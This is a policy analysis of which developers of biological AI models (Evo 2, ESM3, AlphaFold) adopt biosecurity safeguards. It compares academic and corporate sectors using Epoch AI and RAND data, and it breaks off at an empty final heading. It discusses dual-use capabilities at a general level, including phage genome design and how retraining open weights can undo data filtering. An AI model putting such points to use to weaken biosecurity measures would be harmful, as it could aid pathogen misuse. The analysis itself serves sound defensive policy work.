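# Academic and corporate developers of biological AI models: what predicts biosecurity safeguards

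## Biological AI models, their developers and the expected difference between sectors

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Scientists use it to predict or design biological molecules. University groups, companies, nonprofit institutes and government laboratories all build them. Many pose little danger, but some could help a person with bad intentions engineer a pathogen or a toxin. People who work on biosecurity (preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation and release of harmful biological agents) would therefore like to know which developers will take precautions. A common shortcut is to look at the developer's sector, meaning whether it is academic or corporate.

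Frontier LLMs, the leading general-purpose language models, can also help with biology. Their developers follow different practices from the developers of biological AI models, so counting the two kinds of model together would obscure how each group behaves.

### What the models do

RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, designs proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most of a cell's functions. A scientist specifies what a new protein must do, such as bind to a particular spot on a target molecule, and RFdiffusion generates structures that should do this. The scientist then makes the promising ones in the laboratory and tests whether they work. Some of these designs now bind to their targets about as tightly as the antibodies that doctors use as drugs, as Teran noted in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative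 (NTI), a US nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological risks.

Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, does something comparable with DNA. Its training data contained about nine trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA) from all domains of life. To train a DNA model, developers hide letters of a real sequence, have the model guess them, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve the next guess. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares this to working out a blacked-out word from the rest of the sentence. The trained model can score how well any stretch of DNA fits the patterns of natural genomes. A geneticist can score a healthy gene, score it again with one letter changed, and treat a large drop as a sign that the mutation is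 harmful.

The same model can also write new DNA. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) reports that researchers have used it to generate whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the 285 designs they synthesised worked.

Abilities like these can be used for good or harm. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), also written for NTI, gives the example of a tool that estimates how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers want that information, and so would somebody trying to make a virus worse. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot simply remove the harmful function and keep the useful one.

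Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published study in which anyone had designed a new human pathogen with AI and shown in the laboratory that it worked. They judge that hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. The danger also varies widely between tools. Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels. Their example for the lowest level is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules, and their example for the highest is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data. A developer who puts no safeguards on a tool at the lowest level has not been negligent. Academics and companies may build different kinds of tool, so any comparison between them has to account for the tools' risk levels.

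### Safeguards and forms of release

A safeguard is a measure that a developer takes to reduce misuse of a model. The main kinds are these:

- Leaving out training data. The Evo 2 team excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the developers of the protein model ESM3 withheld certain viral sequences, as Euronews (2026) reported.
- Altering the model after its main training, so that it performs worse on hazardous tasks.
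- Filtering, which means screening what users ask for and what the model returns.
- Restricting access. Where access depends on who the user is and how risky the tool is, the arrangement is called managed access.

A pre-release risk assessment is a documented review of misuse risk that a developer makes before deciding whether and how to release a model. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives threat modelling and consultation with biosecurity experts as examples. Such assessments are separate from safeguards, since a developer may review the risk and reasonably conclude that the model needs no safeguard, or may leave out viral data without writing a review.

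Which safeguards a developer can use depends heavily on which components it releases. Carter and Butchello distinguish three: code, training data and weights. The code contains the model's design, and reviewers can often judge a scientific contribution from it alone. A competent user with enough computing power can rebuild the model from the code and training data. The code and weights together make up the finished model, which is ready to run.

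With open weights, anyone can run the model and modify it, for example by removing a built-in filter. The developer cannot monitor use or take the model back. With hosted access, users send requests through the developer's website or programming interface (API) and receive results, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can log requests, flag odd patterns, refuse some outputs and change the rules later. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend lighter checks on users of a hosted tool than on people who download the same tool. They add that hosting can widen access, because a biologist without programming skills or powerful computers can use a website but may not be able to use downloaded weights.

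A developer can offer both hosted access and downloadable weights. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through a hosted service. It also lets people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation download the weights, which gives academic users the form of access that DeepMind controls less. A developer's release strategy is its set of choices about what to make available, to whom and under what licence.

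### The case for sorting developers by sector

Academic careers reward open release, according to Stephen Turner, an academic at the University of Virginia. He serves on promotion and tenure committees, which decide whether university scientists advance and whether they get a permanent post. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a response to Carter and Butchello's proposal, Turner praised the paper but thought it had missed that such committees reward publications, open-source code on GitHub and open weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Even open-source software took years to win recognition, and Turner thought most committees still would not see a managed-access release as a meaningful contribution. An academic who restricts a model therefore gives up credit that a colleague would get for releasing one openly, and also has to keep a hosted service running for the long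 term.

Turner's account is one insider's testimony, but other evidence supports the mechanism it describes. Carter and Butchello interviewed people who had set up or considered managed access for biological tools and data. Several had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back, because most scientific journals and many funders require open data and tools. Managed access also requires money for hosting, legal fees for licences and staff time to check users, and academic developers often have no budget to pay for any of it. Even a simple registration page that checks institutional affiliation is hard to maintain in a group with high staff turnover.

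If all this is right, academics will be generally reluctant to adopt safeguards, they will release weights openly, and when they do adopt a safeguard, they will prefer one that requires no work or spending after publication, such as leaving out data.

The predicted difference between sectors matters because universities produce most of the publicly documented biological AI models, by Epoch AI's count. Corporations are more prominent among the best-known models.

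Drug and biotechnology companies, by contrast, generally treat their data and models as property and guard them closely. Teran reports that Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, two companies that design drugs with AI, give outsiders no access to their latest models. An outsider would have to steal such a model to misuse it, even if no one at the company had ever thought about biosecurity.

A company that sells hosted access is also better placed to go further, because it already has user accounts, contracts, payment records and probably a lawyer, which are a good part of what managed access requires. A news story linking it to bioweapons could also put off customers and damage its reputation with investors. A university laboratory has a reputation to protect too, but it does not lose sales. These expectations are sensible, but they rest on general reasoning about how firms behave rather than on measurements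 of developers, so they deserve less weight than the evidence about journals and budgets.

The law adds some pressure in the same direction. Ruiz Serra and colleagues observe that oversight of biological AI models usually begins only when a developer markets a system for a specific medical purpose, and that the European Union's AI Act largely exempts models used for scientific research. Developers who don't sell their models may therefore never face regulatory oversight.

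Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on AI-enabled bioweapons from the policy research organisation RAND, told Axios in August 2026 that many of the tools and much of the data from pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies are proprietary, so access is already restricted (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Guerra was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from academia and research institutes. Guerra argued for tiers of access that would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets.

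Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 state-of-the-art biological tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, so developers were not systematically holding back the riskier tools.

### What the sector label may be standing in for

Guerra's remark is about openness, and it mentions academia as one of the places where open tools originate. A company that published its models' weights would raise the same concern. Boltz is one such company. Its Boltz-2 is a widely used open model for predicting protein structures, and the company has also signed an agreement with Pfizer to train models on the drug maker's private data. Ruiz Serra and colleagues find that academic groups and companies both release models through public hubs to gain visibility. They also find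 that many models begin in a university and move to a start-up, so the developer's sector depends on when it is recorded.

The argument from resources has a similar weakness. The best-equipped organisations in Carter and Butchello's case studies were US national laboratories, whose staff were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and procedures to manage access even to very large models. National laboratories are neither universities nor companies, but they resemble big companies in size.

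A firm that keeps its model's weights secret to protect its revenue reduces misuse as a side effect, and Carter and Butchello accept that commercial platforms may meet some biosecurity needs without intending to. But this protection lasts only as long as the firm has a commercial reason for secrecy. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing what a closed model can do, or whether the company ever assessed its risks. The restricted access that Guerra described therefore does protect against misuse, but it is weak evidence that companies adopt safeguards, meaning measures intended to prevent misuse.

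Academics may be easier to persuade than their incentives suggest. Aharony expects university researchers to resist closed models but thinks they are more open to a culture of responsibility and to safety practices in general. Aharony offers no data for this opinion, though it fits the prediction that academics will accept safeguards that still let them publish.

Some developers fit neither the academic nor the corporate label. The Arc Institute is a nonprofit that releases large models, and Biohub, a philanthropic research organisation, has acquired EvolutionaryScale, the start-up that made ESM3. If such cases are common, classifying developers by sector will misdescribe a good share of the field, and predicting safeguards will require another variable, for which there are three candidates.

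Release strategy, business model and funding source might each predict safeguards better than sector does. A developer that hosts a model can apply filters and check users, but publishing the weights mostly rules out both. The business model is how an organisation expects to earn money from a model, if it expects to at all. A firm that sells access to a model has commercial reasons to control it that a firm giving its model away to attract partners lacks. The funding source is whoever provides the money or computing time, whether government, philanthropy, investors or a corporate partner. A funder can attach conditions to a grant, and those conditions would bind a university and a start-up equally.

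### Who needs the answer

According to Euronews, no universal framework governs the datasets used to train biological AI models. Developers who leave out high-risk data do so voluntarily. Anyone who hopes to influence these decisions has limited time and money, and has to guess where their efforts will make a difference.

Organizations that write guidance, such as NTI, need to know which developers they are writing for. A doctoral student cannot use advice that assumes a legal department, and guidance on journal policies matters little to a firm that does not publish.

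Funders face the choice before a model exists. Slides from the National Academies' *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025) workshop describe the Bio Funders Compact, a public commitment by bioscience funders to review biosecurity risks before awarding money. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is going further by building tiered managed access into its own platform of data and AI tools for pandemic preparedness. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. This would address Turner's complaint about cost, but not the problem with the committees.

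A bad proxy matters most for regulators and legislators, because a rule that applies to companies can miss an identical model from an institute, and a rule that exempts research can miss a company's open release. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in 2025 that would set up a framework against the misuse of certain biotechnology products, with provisions for screening and for reporting suspicious transactions, as Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress last updated on 16 November, Congress may continue to assess how AI models affect the biological sciences.

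## Counting safeguards and comparing the sectors

Comparing how often companies and academics adopt safeguards requires a definition of adoption. One could count the developers who have signed a public commitment, done a risk assessment before release, documented a safeguard, or implemented a safeguard that makes the model appreciably harder to misuse.

These measures often give different results. A laboratory head can sign a statement and then release a model with nothing held back. A team can leave viral sequences out of its training data and report this in its paper, but somebody else can then retrain the published weights on viral sequences. A count of signatures would favour the laboratory head over the team, and a count of documented safeguards would do the reverse, so the choice of measure could determine which sector scores higher.

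### Signing a commitment

Signatures are the easiest thing to count. In March 2024, a group of protein designers published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), which grew out of a summit the Institute for Protein Design hosted in October 2023. A UW Medicine press release, *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, described the early signers as more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries. A week after publication, there were 154 signers from 28 countries, according to *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), a Rosetta Commons notice to the community around the Rosetta protein-modelling software. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* gives a 2024 total of over 170 signers, all leaders of research teams.

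The newsletter item *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* reported that the signers made ten voluntary commitments. They promised to avoid research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse, to report research practices that concern them, and to evaluate the risks of their models. A policy article, *AI and biosecurity* (2024), describes the evaluation commitment more specifically, saying that signers promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and run them before releasing models.

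The signers also promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A designed protein is only a computer file until someone makes it, usually by ordering DNA that encodes it and putting that DNA into cells. The signers therefore regard DNA manufacture as a key checkpoint, The Decoder reported. But the promise covers only purchases by the signers' own laboratories, so it doesn't stop a stranger from downloading a signer's model and ordering DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen.

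Under the statement, open access is the norm, but developers may need to restrict a system whose risks remain unresolved. Each signer decides when a restriction is needed. The statement's suggested ways of carrying out each commitment are optional. The signers also say they believe the benefits of current AI for protein design far outweigh the potential for harm. A scientist who holds that belief could test a model, judge the results acceptable and release it with no safeguards, without obviously breaking any of these commitments.

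A meeting in January 2025 built on the commitments. Its report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommends action mainly on DNA screening, risk-benefit assessment and forums for discussion. These may be worthwhile, but none is a safeguard on a model.

The signers came from both sectors. They include two Nobel laureates in chemistry, David Baker, director of the Institute for Protein Design, and Frances Arnold of Caltech. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also signed, as did Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. They signed as individuals, so Horvitz's signature does not commit Microsoft.

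The technology news site GeekWire reported that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signers, but a company spokesperson told the site that DeepMind had carried out a comprehensive consultation before releasing AlphaFold. If so, DeepMind did something close to a pre-release risk assessment without signing, and a count of signatures would rank it below a signer that had done nothing similar. The policy article called the statement a crucial first step but said governments should not rely on voluntary agreements alone. Two of the article's authors had signed the statement as supporters.

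### How Epoch AI counted safeguards

The largest count of documented safeguards is a 2026 Epoch AI survey commissioned by Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The researchers searched three databases of scientific papers using keywords for each type of biological tool and found about 34,000 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and discarded papers that did not describe a relevant new model. After a second round of filtering on the full texts, a language model recorded each remaining biological model's name, type, training data and safeguards, and how it was released.

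The finished database covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including frontier LLMs. Epoch AI called 72 of them notable, for reasons such as a prominent developer, publication in *Nature* or *Science*, or more than 100 citations. A researcher reviewed each of these 72 models by hand. The researchers also checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

The instructions to the language model defined safeguards fairly strictly. Developers got credit for removing the genomes of dangerous pathogens from the training data for safety reasons, but not for removing low-quality sequences for technical reasons. A statement that the benefits of open access outweigh any theoretical risk was classed as a justification, which counted neither as a safeguard nor as a risk assessment. Signing the 2024 commitments also earned no credit, because the instructions did not count a statement of values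 as an action.

These rules make the positive findings credible, but the total is probably somewhat too low. The researchers checked every safeguard the language model reported, which would have caught its false positives. But outside the notable models, they did not recheck papers where it found none, so the count excludes any safeguards it missed.

The instructions also had no category for restrictions on who may use a model. The categories were curation of training data, pre-release evaluation, pre-release risk assessment, and technical measures against hazardous output. Epoch AI reports access restrictions in its results, so the researchers must have recorded some at another stage, but the language model may well have missed papers whose only safeguard was checking users. This would undercount safeguards among developers that offer hosted access, many of which are probably companies.

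### The results, with the counts reconstructed

Epoch AI found a documented safeguard for 3.2% of the models, a documented risk assessment for 2.5%, and an evaluation of dangerous capabilities for 2.3%. Among frontier LLMs, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

The survey reports these results as percentages, but they imply that about 38 of the 1,196 models (3.2%) have safeguards. The only way to divide 38 that fits both the 95% and the 1.4% is 21 of 22 frontier LLMs and 17 of the 1,174 other models.

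The survey's breakdown by type of safeguard gives a check on this. Among the other models with safeguards, 65% had safety techniques applied after the main training, 35% had filtered training data and 6% had filters on inputs or outputs during use. Those percentages match 11, 6 and 1 out of 17 models, and no whole numbers out of 16 or 18 give all three.

The same method works for risk assessments and evaluations, because Epoch AI reports that frontier LLMs account for 60% of the models with assessments and 68% of those with evaluations. The counts in the table below are reconstructed from rounded figures, not published by Epoch AI, and could be off if any of the percentages is based on a slightly different total.

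| | Frontier LLMs | Other models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the database | 22 | 1,174 | 1,196 |
| With a documented safeguard | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) | 38 (3.2%) |
| With a risk assessment | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) | 30 (2.5%) |
| With a risk-related evaluation | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) | 28 (2.3%) |

Outside the frontier LLMs, 17 models have safeguards and 12 have risk assessments. Some models appear in both counts. Evo 2, for instance, was trained on filtered data, and its developers also reported work on risk before its release. Someone choosing which developers to approach would probably do best to use documented safeguards as the main measure and record assessments beside them, since a developer who has done an assessment has at least thought about misuse.

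In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI described an earlier, smaller dataset of more than 360 biological models, fewer than 3% of which had safeguards. The most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more. The two surveys measured different things, so their similar overall rates don't show that adoption held steady. The earlier dataset prioritized models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact and counted risk evaluations as safeguards. The later survey covered far more obscure models, reported evaluations separately and included frontier LLMs in its 3.2%. Without those LLMs, its rate was less than half the earlier figure, which may reflect the wider search rather than developers becoming less careful.

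The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of AI risk, gives a third figure, that 3% of 375 biological tools had safeguards. Its total number of tools is so close to the 2025 dataset's that the two may share a source, which makes it risky to treat the figure as independent confirmation.

### How pooling makes companies look safer

Universities built most of the models in the database, followed by research institutes, but corporations are far more prominent among the 72 notable models. Safeguards are also more common among the notable models, at 35% compared with 3.2% for the whole database. These two differences alone do not show that corporate developers of biological AI models are more careful than other developers.

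Nearly all frontier LLMs come from companies, so any corporate total that includes them will look good whatever the other companies do. Suppose, for illustration, that companies built 150 of the 1,196 models: the 22 frontier LLMs and 128 biological AI models. Suppose also that companies put safeguards on their biological AI models as often as everyone else, at 1.4%. About two of the 128 would then have safeguards. Adding the 21 frontier LLMs that have safeguards would bring the corporate total to 23 of 150, or 15%. Everyone else would have safeguards on 15 of 1,046 models, or 1.4%. Companies would look more than ten times as careful as other developers, even though both groups safeguarded their biological AI models at the same rate.

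The frontier LLMs may also partly explain why companies are prominent among the notable models. If all 22 are in that group, as seems likely, they make up about 30% of it, and any corporate protein models would add to the corporate share.

Companies that build frontier LLMs take more precautions. NTI's *Risky Business* credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with adopting responsible-use policies, modelling how misuse might happen, and trying to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests. Many developers of biological AI models, by contrast, have not begun to address misuse. The three companies also have written policies that tie stronger safeguards to a model's capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. These policies cover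 a general-purpose product used by a very large public, so they are weak evidence of what a drug-design start-up will do.

A company can also develop both frontier LLMs and biological AI models. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini LLMs as well as the biological models AlphaFold and AlphaProteo. It gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. That restriction is evidence of how a corporate developer safeguards biological AI models, but the filters on Gemini are not.

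### Language-model agents among the other 17

Without the frontier LLMs, Epoch AI's database still includes research agents as well as biological AI models. These agents plan experiments, review literature or operate other software for a biologist. Many are existing language models with biological instructions and tools added, and the survey's rules explicitly include such wrappers. Evo 2 and Google's AI Co-Scientist are the survey's two examples of systems other than frontier LLMs whose developers assess risk before release. The latter is an agent built on a language model, so at least one of the apparent biological adopters is not a biological AI model. It is unclear from the survey whether the AI Co-Scientist is also one of the 17 models with safeguards.

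The types of safeguard give some idea of how many of the 17 might be agents. The six entries with filtered training data are probably biological AI models, because a system that only calls other models has no training data of its own to filter. Epoch AI names two of the six, Evo 2 and the open-weights version of ESM3.

The 11 entries that used safety techniques after training are harder to classify. The survey's examples include teaching a model to refuse requests for pathogen sequences and giving it a standing safety instruction. Refusals and instructions make most sense for a system that a person talks to, because a model that takes in a protein's shape and returns a sequence can't read an instruction. But developers can train some biological AI models to perform badly on viruses, and Chan and colleagues list selective unlearning of virus-related knowledge among the safeguards that developers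 have tried.

So the number of biological AI models with documented safeguards is between 6 and 17. If it is 6, the rate falls from 1.4% to about 0.5%, or slightly more if the agents are also removed from the total. Either way, 1.4% slightly overstates the adoption rate among biological AI developers, unless the survey missed many safeguards.

### What is missing for a comparison by sector

Epoch AI does not publish a safeguard rate for universities or for companies, and outsiders can't calculate one because the public version of its database shows who built a model but not whether it has safeguards. Researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for the safeguard information. Villalobos and Atanasov explained in 2025 that the same policy was meant to protect sensitive information. This is reasonable, since a public list of capable models without safeguards would help people who want to misuse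 them.

Even with the full data, the comparison would be incomplete. Epoch AI records the developer's organisation or country for only 865 of the models, about 72%, because it links models to organisations through their papers, which does not always capture every institution. If models with safeguards are as likely as the rest to lack this information, about five of the 17 have no recorded developer, though the manual checks may have filled some of these in.

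The small number of adopters also makes the sectors hard to compare. In the illustration above, where sector makes no difference, companies should account for about two of the 17 adopters. About one time in ten, they would account for four or more by chance, and their adoption rate would then appear to be two and a half times everyone else's. Chance could easily produce a modest difference between sectors or hide a real one, so only a very large gap would be convincing.

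The survey also covers only what developers publish. The researchers searched for papers and added notable models they already knew about, so a company that trains a model for its own drug programme and writes nothing about it will not appear. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into such in-house models, which Guerra described to Axios as already restricted. Including them might raise the corporate rate, because some companies may have careful internal rules, or lower it, because a company that never intends to release a model has little reason to document a safeguard.

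Publication habits also affect which safeguards are counted for the models that do appear. A university group that leaves out viral data will normally say so in its paper's methods section, but a company that checks its customers may mention this in a contract or on a product page, which the survey would not normally cover. A count of documented safeguards therefore favours developers who write papers, and similar rates for companies and universities would not prove that they took similar care.

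The survey shows that safeguards are very rare outside frontier LLMs. On this evidence, predicting "no documented safeguard" for every biological AI model, regardless of the developer's sector, would be right at least 98% of the time, so a predictor is useful only if it helps identify the few exceptions. The survey neither establishes nor refutes that companies building biological AI models adopt safeguards more often than academics do.

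### Which models needed a safeguard

Many of these models are not dangerous, so a safeguard rate of about 1% is not necessarily alarming. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created the Global Risk Index to identify the tools that deserve concern. Their team collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and chose 57 state-of-the-art ones to assess closely (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They rated each tool on the capabilities that would matter for misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the results into one score.

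RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case. It found no need for immediate action on the other 29. RAND had selected leading tools, so the 23% rated Red is not an estimate for biological AI models in general. The dangerous share is probably lower among the obscure models that make up most of Epoch AI's database.

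The most quoted figure from the index, given in the previous section, is that 61.5% of the tools of greatest concern are fully open. That percentage is consistent with eight of 13 tools, so one more or one fewer open tool would change it by nearly eight points. The decimal place suggests more precision than a group of 13 can give.

The figure is also weak because availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than a closed tool with the same abilities. The Red group would contain many open tools even if developers paid some attention to risk. Openness was also common across the 57 tools as a whole. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% had at least one open-source component, which fits a count of 47. The lack of correlation between capability and accessibility is better evidence that developers were not holding back the riskier tools, because that comparison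 keeps the two ratings separate.

The most useful number for comparing the sectors would be the share of Red tools with safeguards, for academic and corporate developers separately, but nobody has published it. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which 57 tools the team assessed. Outsiders therefore cannot sort the Red ones by developer. A researcher with access to RAND's list and Epoch AI's full data could make the comparison using the Red tools that appear in both. It would cover at most 13 tools, but it would concern the developers whose choices matter most.

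RAND is turning the index into a continuously updated observatory, with public summaries, more detailed assessments for trusted governments and a self-assessment calculator for developers. It expects the assessments to identify sectors that need closer scrutiny. A comparison like the one described here may therefore eventually exist, though perhaps not in public.

### Whether the safeguards work

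Neither of Epoch AI's surveys tests whether a safeguard works, and the 2026 survey warns against treating a safeguard's presence as proof that nobody can misuse the model. Aharony objects that such catalogues can record whether a developer reports a safeguard, but not necessarily what the model enables people to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have not thoroughly tested many of the safeguards on biological and chemical tools.

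The best recent evidence concerns training data filtering. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering is effective and selective, but that the protection does not necessarily last once the weights are open.

This affects the comparison between sectors, because in a tally of documented safeguards, filtered training data counts the same whether the model's weights are freely downloadable or the model runs on a hosted service that the developer monitors. If academics do prefer safeguards that need no upkeep, as predicted, they will look better in a tally of documented safeguards than in a tally of durable ones. Epoch AI's two examples of models with filtered training data do not test this prediction, because Evo 2 came from a nonprofit institute and its partners, and ESM3 came from a start-up.

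## Classifying developers that fit neither sector

The Arc Institute, which released Evo 2, is neither a university nor a company. Both of the project's senior scientists hold university posts, and a chip maker supplied the computers, so analysts could reasonably classify the model as either academic or corporate. Because Evo 2 is one of the few biological AI models with a documented safeguard, that choice alone could change the result of a comparison between the sectors.

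An analyst can avoid the choice by recording five facts about each release and checking whether they point to the same sector.

### Five facts in place of one label

It is better to classify each model release than each organisation, and to date each entry, because an organisation's owners, staff and partners change between models.

| Fact | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Registration, the organisation's own description | Decides which laws and funders' rules apply |
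| Control of the release decision | The account that hosts the weights, interviews with the developers | Identifies whom to persuade |
| Authors' employers | The paper's affiliations and competing interests, staff pages | Shows what the authors' careers reward |
| Supplier of computing power | Acknowledgements, technical reports | Reveals who else could have set conditions |
| Owner of the rights | Licence, copyright notice | Shows who can sell the model or change its terms |

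The analyst then labels each fact as university, nonprofit, company or government. If all five labels match, a single label for the developer is accurate and saves time. If they differ, the analyst keeps them separate and uses the one relevant to the question. For example, someone drafting a law needs to know the developer's legal form, and someone who wants a team to leave out pathogen data needs to know who controls the release.

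When an author holds two posts, the analyst should record both, along with who pays the salary. If the partners describe the project differently, the analyst should record both descriptions. Unknown facts should stay blank, since inferring them from the sector label would defeat the purpose of recording them.

### Who made Evo 2

Arc Institute describes itself as an independent nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto, California. *Massive Foundation Model for Biomolecular Sciences Now Available via NVIDIA BioNeMo*, by Anthony Costa, puts Arc's founding donations at $650 million. Costa directs digital biology at NVIDIA, the chip maker that worked with Arc on the model.

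The authors' employers are harder to classify. At its launch, Arc Institute promised to fund its core investigators' salaries, staff and projects for renewable eight-year terms. Those investigators can also hold tenured posts at Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, or the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and doctoral students from the three universities can do their research in Arc's laboratories. Hani Goodarzi, one of Evo 2's authors, was already a UCSF professor when Arc made Goodarzi a core investigator (Gadye, 2023, *From AI to Cancer, Arc Institute Supports Curiosity-Driven Science at UCSF*). Listing only UCSF as such an investigator's affiliation would hide the fact that a private institute was paying for the work.

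The Evo 2 paper has 62 authors. One of its two senior authors, Patrick Hsu, co-founded Arc and is an assistant professor at Berkeley. The other, Brian Hie, is an assistant professor at Stanford and has a visiting post at Arc. Costa and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, are also authors. Brockman spent part of a sabbatical on the model's architecture, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). Goodfire, an AI research company, helped build a tool for viewing the biological features the model learned.

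Evo 2 is a joint academic and corporate project by its author list, but people can be listed as authors for contributing to a model without having a say over its release. Although OpenAI's president helped with the architecture, nothing suggests that OpenAI had any part in the decision about the release.

The partners also disagree about whose project it was. Arc's 2025 announcement described the developers as scientists from Arc and NVIDIA who had brought in university collaborators. Costa wrote that Arc and Stanford led the collaboration. In Stanford Report's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology*, Hie named Stanford, NVIDIA and Arc as the three main institutions and added that Arc is itself a collaboration among universities. NVIDIA offers the model to its own customers, but its *evo2-40b* includes a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. The notice is probably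 meant to limit NVIDIA's legal responsibility. It is good evidence about ownership but poor evidence about who did the work, since Costa reported that NVIDIA's engineers collaborated closely on scaling the model up.

NVIDIA provided the computing power for Evo 2 through its cloud service, where the team trained the largest version on 2,048 H100 chips for several months. When Arc Institute announced its partnership with NVIDIA, before Evo 2 came out, it committed to sharing its upcoming models through BioNeMo, NVIDIA's open-source software for biomolecular research. The plan to share the model widely was therefore part of an arrangement with a company.

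Arc appears to hold the rights to the weights, or at least the right to license them, though the universities may have a share. The weights are in Arc's own Hugging Face account under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Arc Institute's *evo2_7b* shows for the smaller version. This licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, and Arc cannot revoke it for people who comply with its terms. NVIDIA applies separate terms to the version it hosts. It could check users or screen outputs there, but anyone it turned away could download the weights.

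Who controlled the release is the least certain of the five facts. Costa credited Arc with releasing the model, but according to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), Hie offers Evo 2 open source and free. Hie told Stanford Report that the team felt it had to share the model quickly because it might help with human disease. The file history on Hugging Face shows updates by a user called gbrixi, presumably Garyk Brixi, a Stanford graduate student and the paper's first author. None of these sources mentions a committee or officer at Arc who had to approve the release. The research leaders, who belong to both a nonprofit and a university, most likely made the decision with Arc's support.

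Evo 2 therefore counts as a nonprofit model by legal form, and probably also by who holds the rights to it. It counts largely as a university model by its senior authors' posts, and as a corporate model by the source of its computing power.

### What the team did about risk, and who decided

Arc Institute's team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) from Evo 2's training data but kept bacteriophages. According to the institute's March 2026 update on Evo 2, the team confirmed that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses.

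The team also red-teamed Evo 2, meaning they tried to make it produce dangerous output. Arc reported that when they prompted the model for proteins from pathogenic viruses, the resulting sequences were "effectively random". Very few biological AI models have had a real evaluation like this. Arc's summary covers only the model as released, not what it could do after further training on the viruses left out of its training data.

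The team sought advice from Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of Hernandez-Boussard's laboratory. Hernandez-Boussard, Jaspreet Pannu and Madelena Ng co-wrote both the Evo 2 paper and *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 policy article that called on governments to evaluate advanced models and impose safety measures if necessary. These advisers knew the subject, and joining the project may have let them influence the training data, which a reviewer who arrives just before publication cannot do. But they shared credit for the model, so they were not independent reviewers.

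Every account attributes the decision to the scientists. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Hie told Zimmer (2026) of *The New York Times*. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the precaution all the more commendable because developers get no guidance on what to do. There is no sign that NVIDIA, a donor or a regulator asked for it. Classing Evo 2 as corporate because of its computing power would credit companies with a choice that university scientists seem to have made.

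The choice also fits the prediction that academics will prefer safeguards that need no upkeep, though lack of money cannot be the reason in this case. Arc is rich by the standards of a university laboratory, and NVIDIA was already running a hosted version, so the team could probably have kept the weights private.

Hie justified openness to Stanford University by saying that free availability is essential to speeding up research, and that natural pathogens are a greater danger than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. Career incentives may also have played a part. Arc's founders hoped to free scientists from the pressure to win grants, individual credit and prestigious publications. But Hsu and Hie are assistant professors, a rank that usually comes before tenure, so the promotion committees Turner described may still matter to them.

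### The bacteriophage genomes of August 2026

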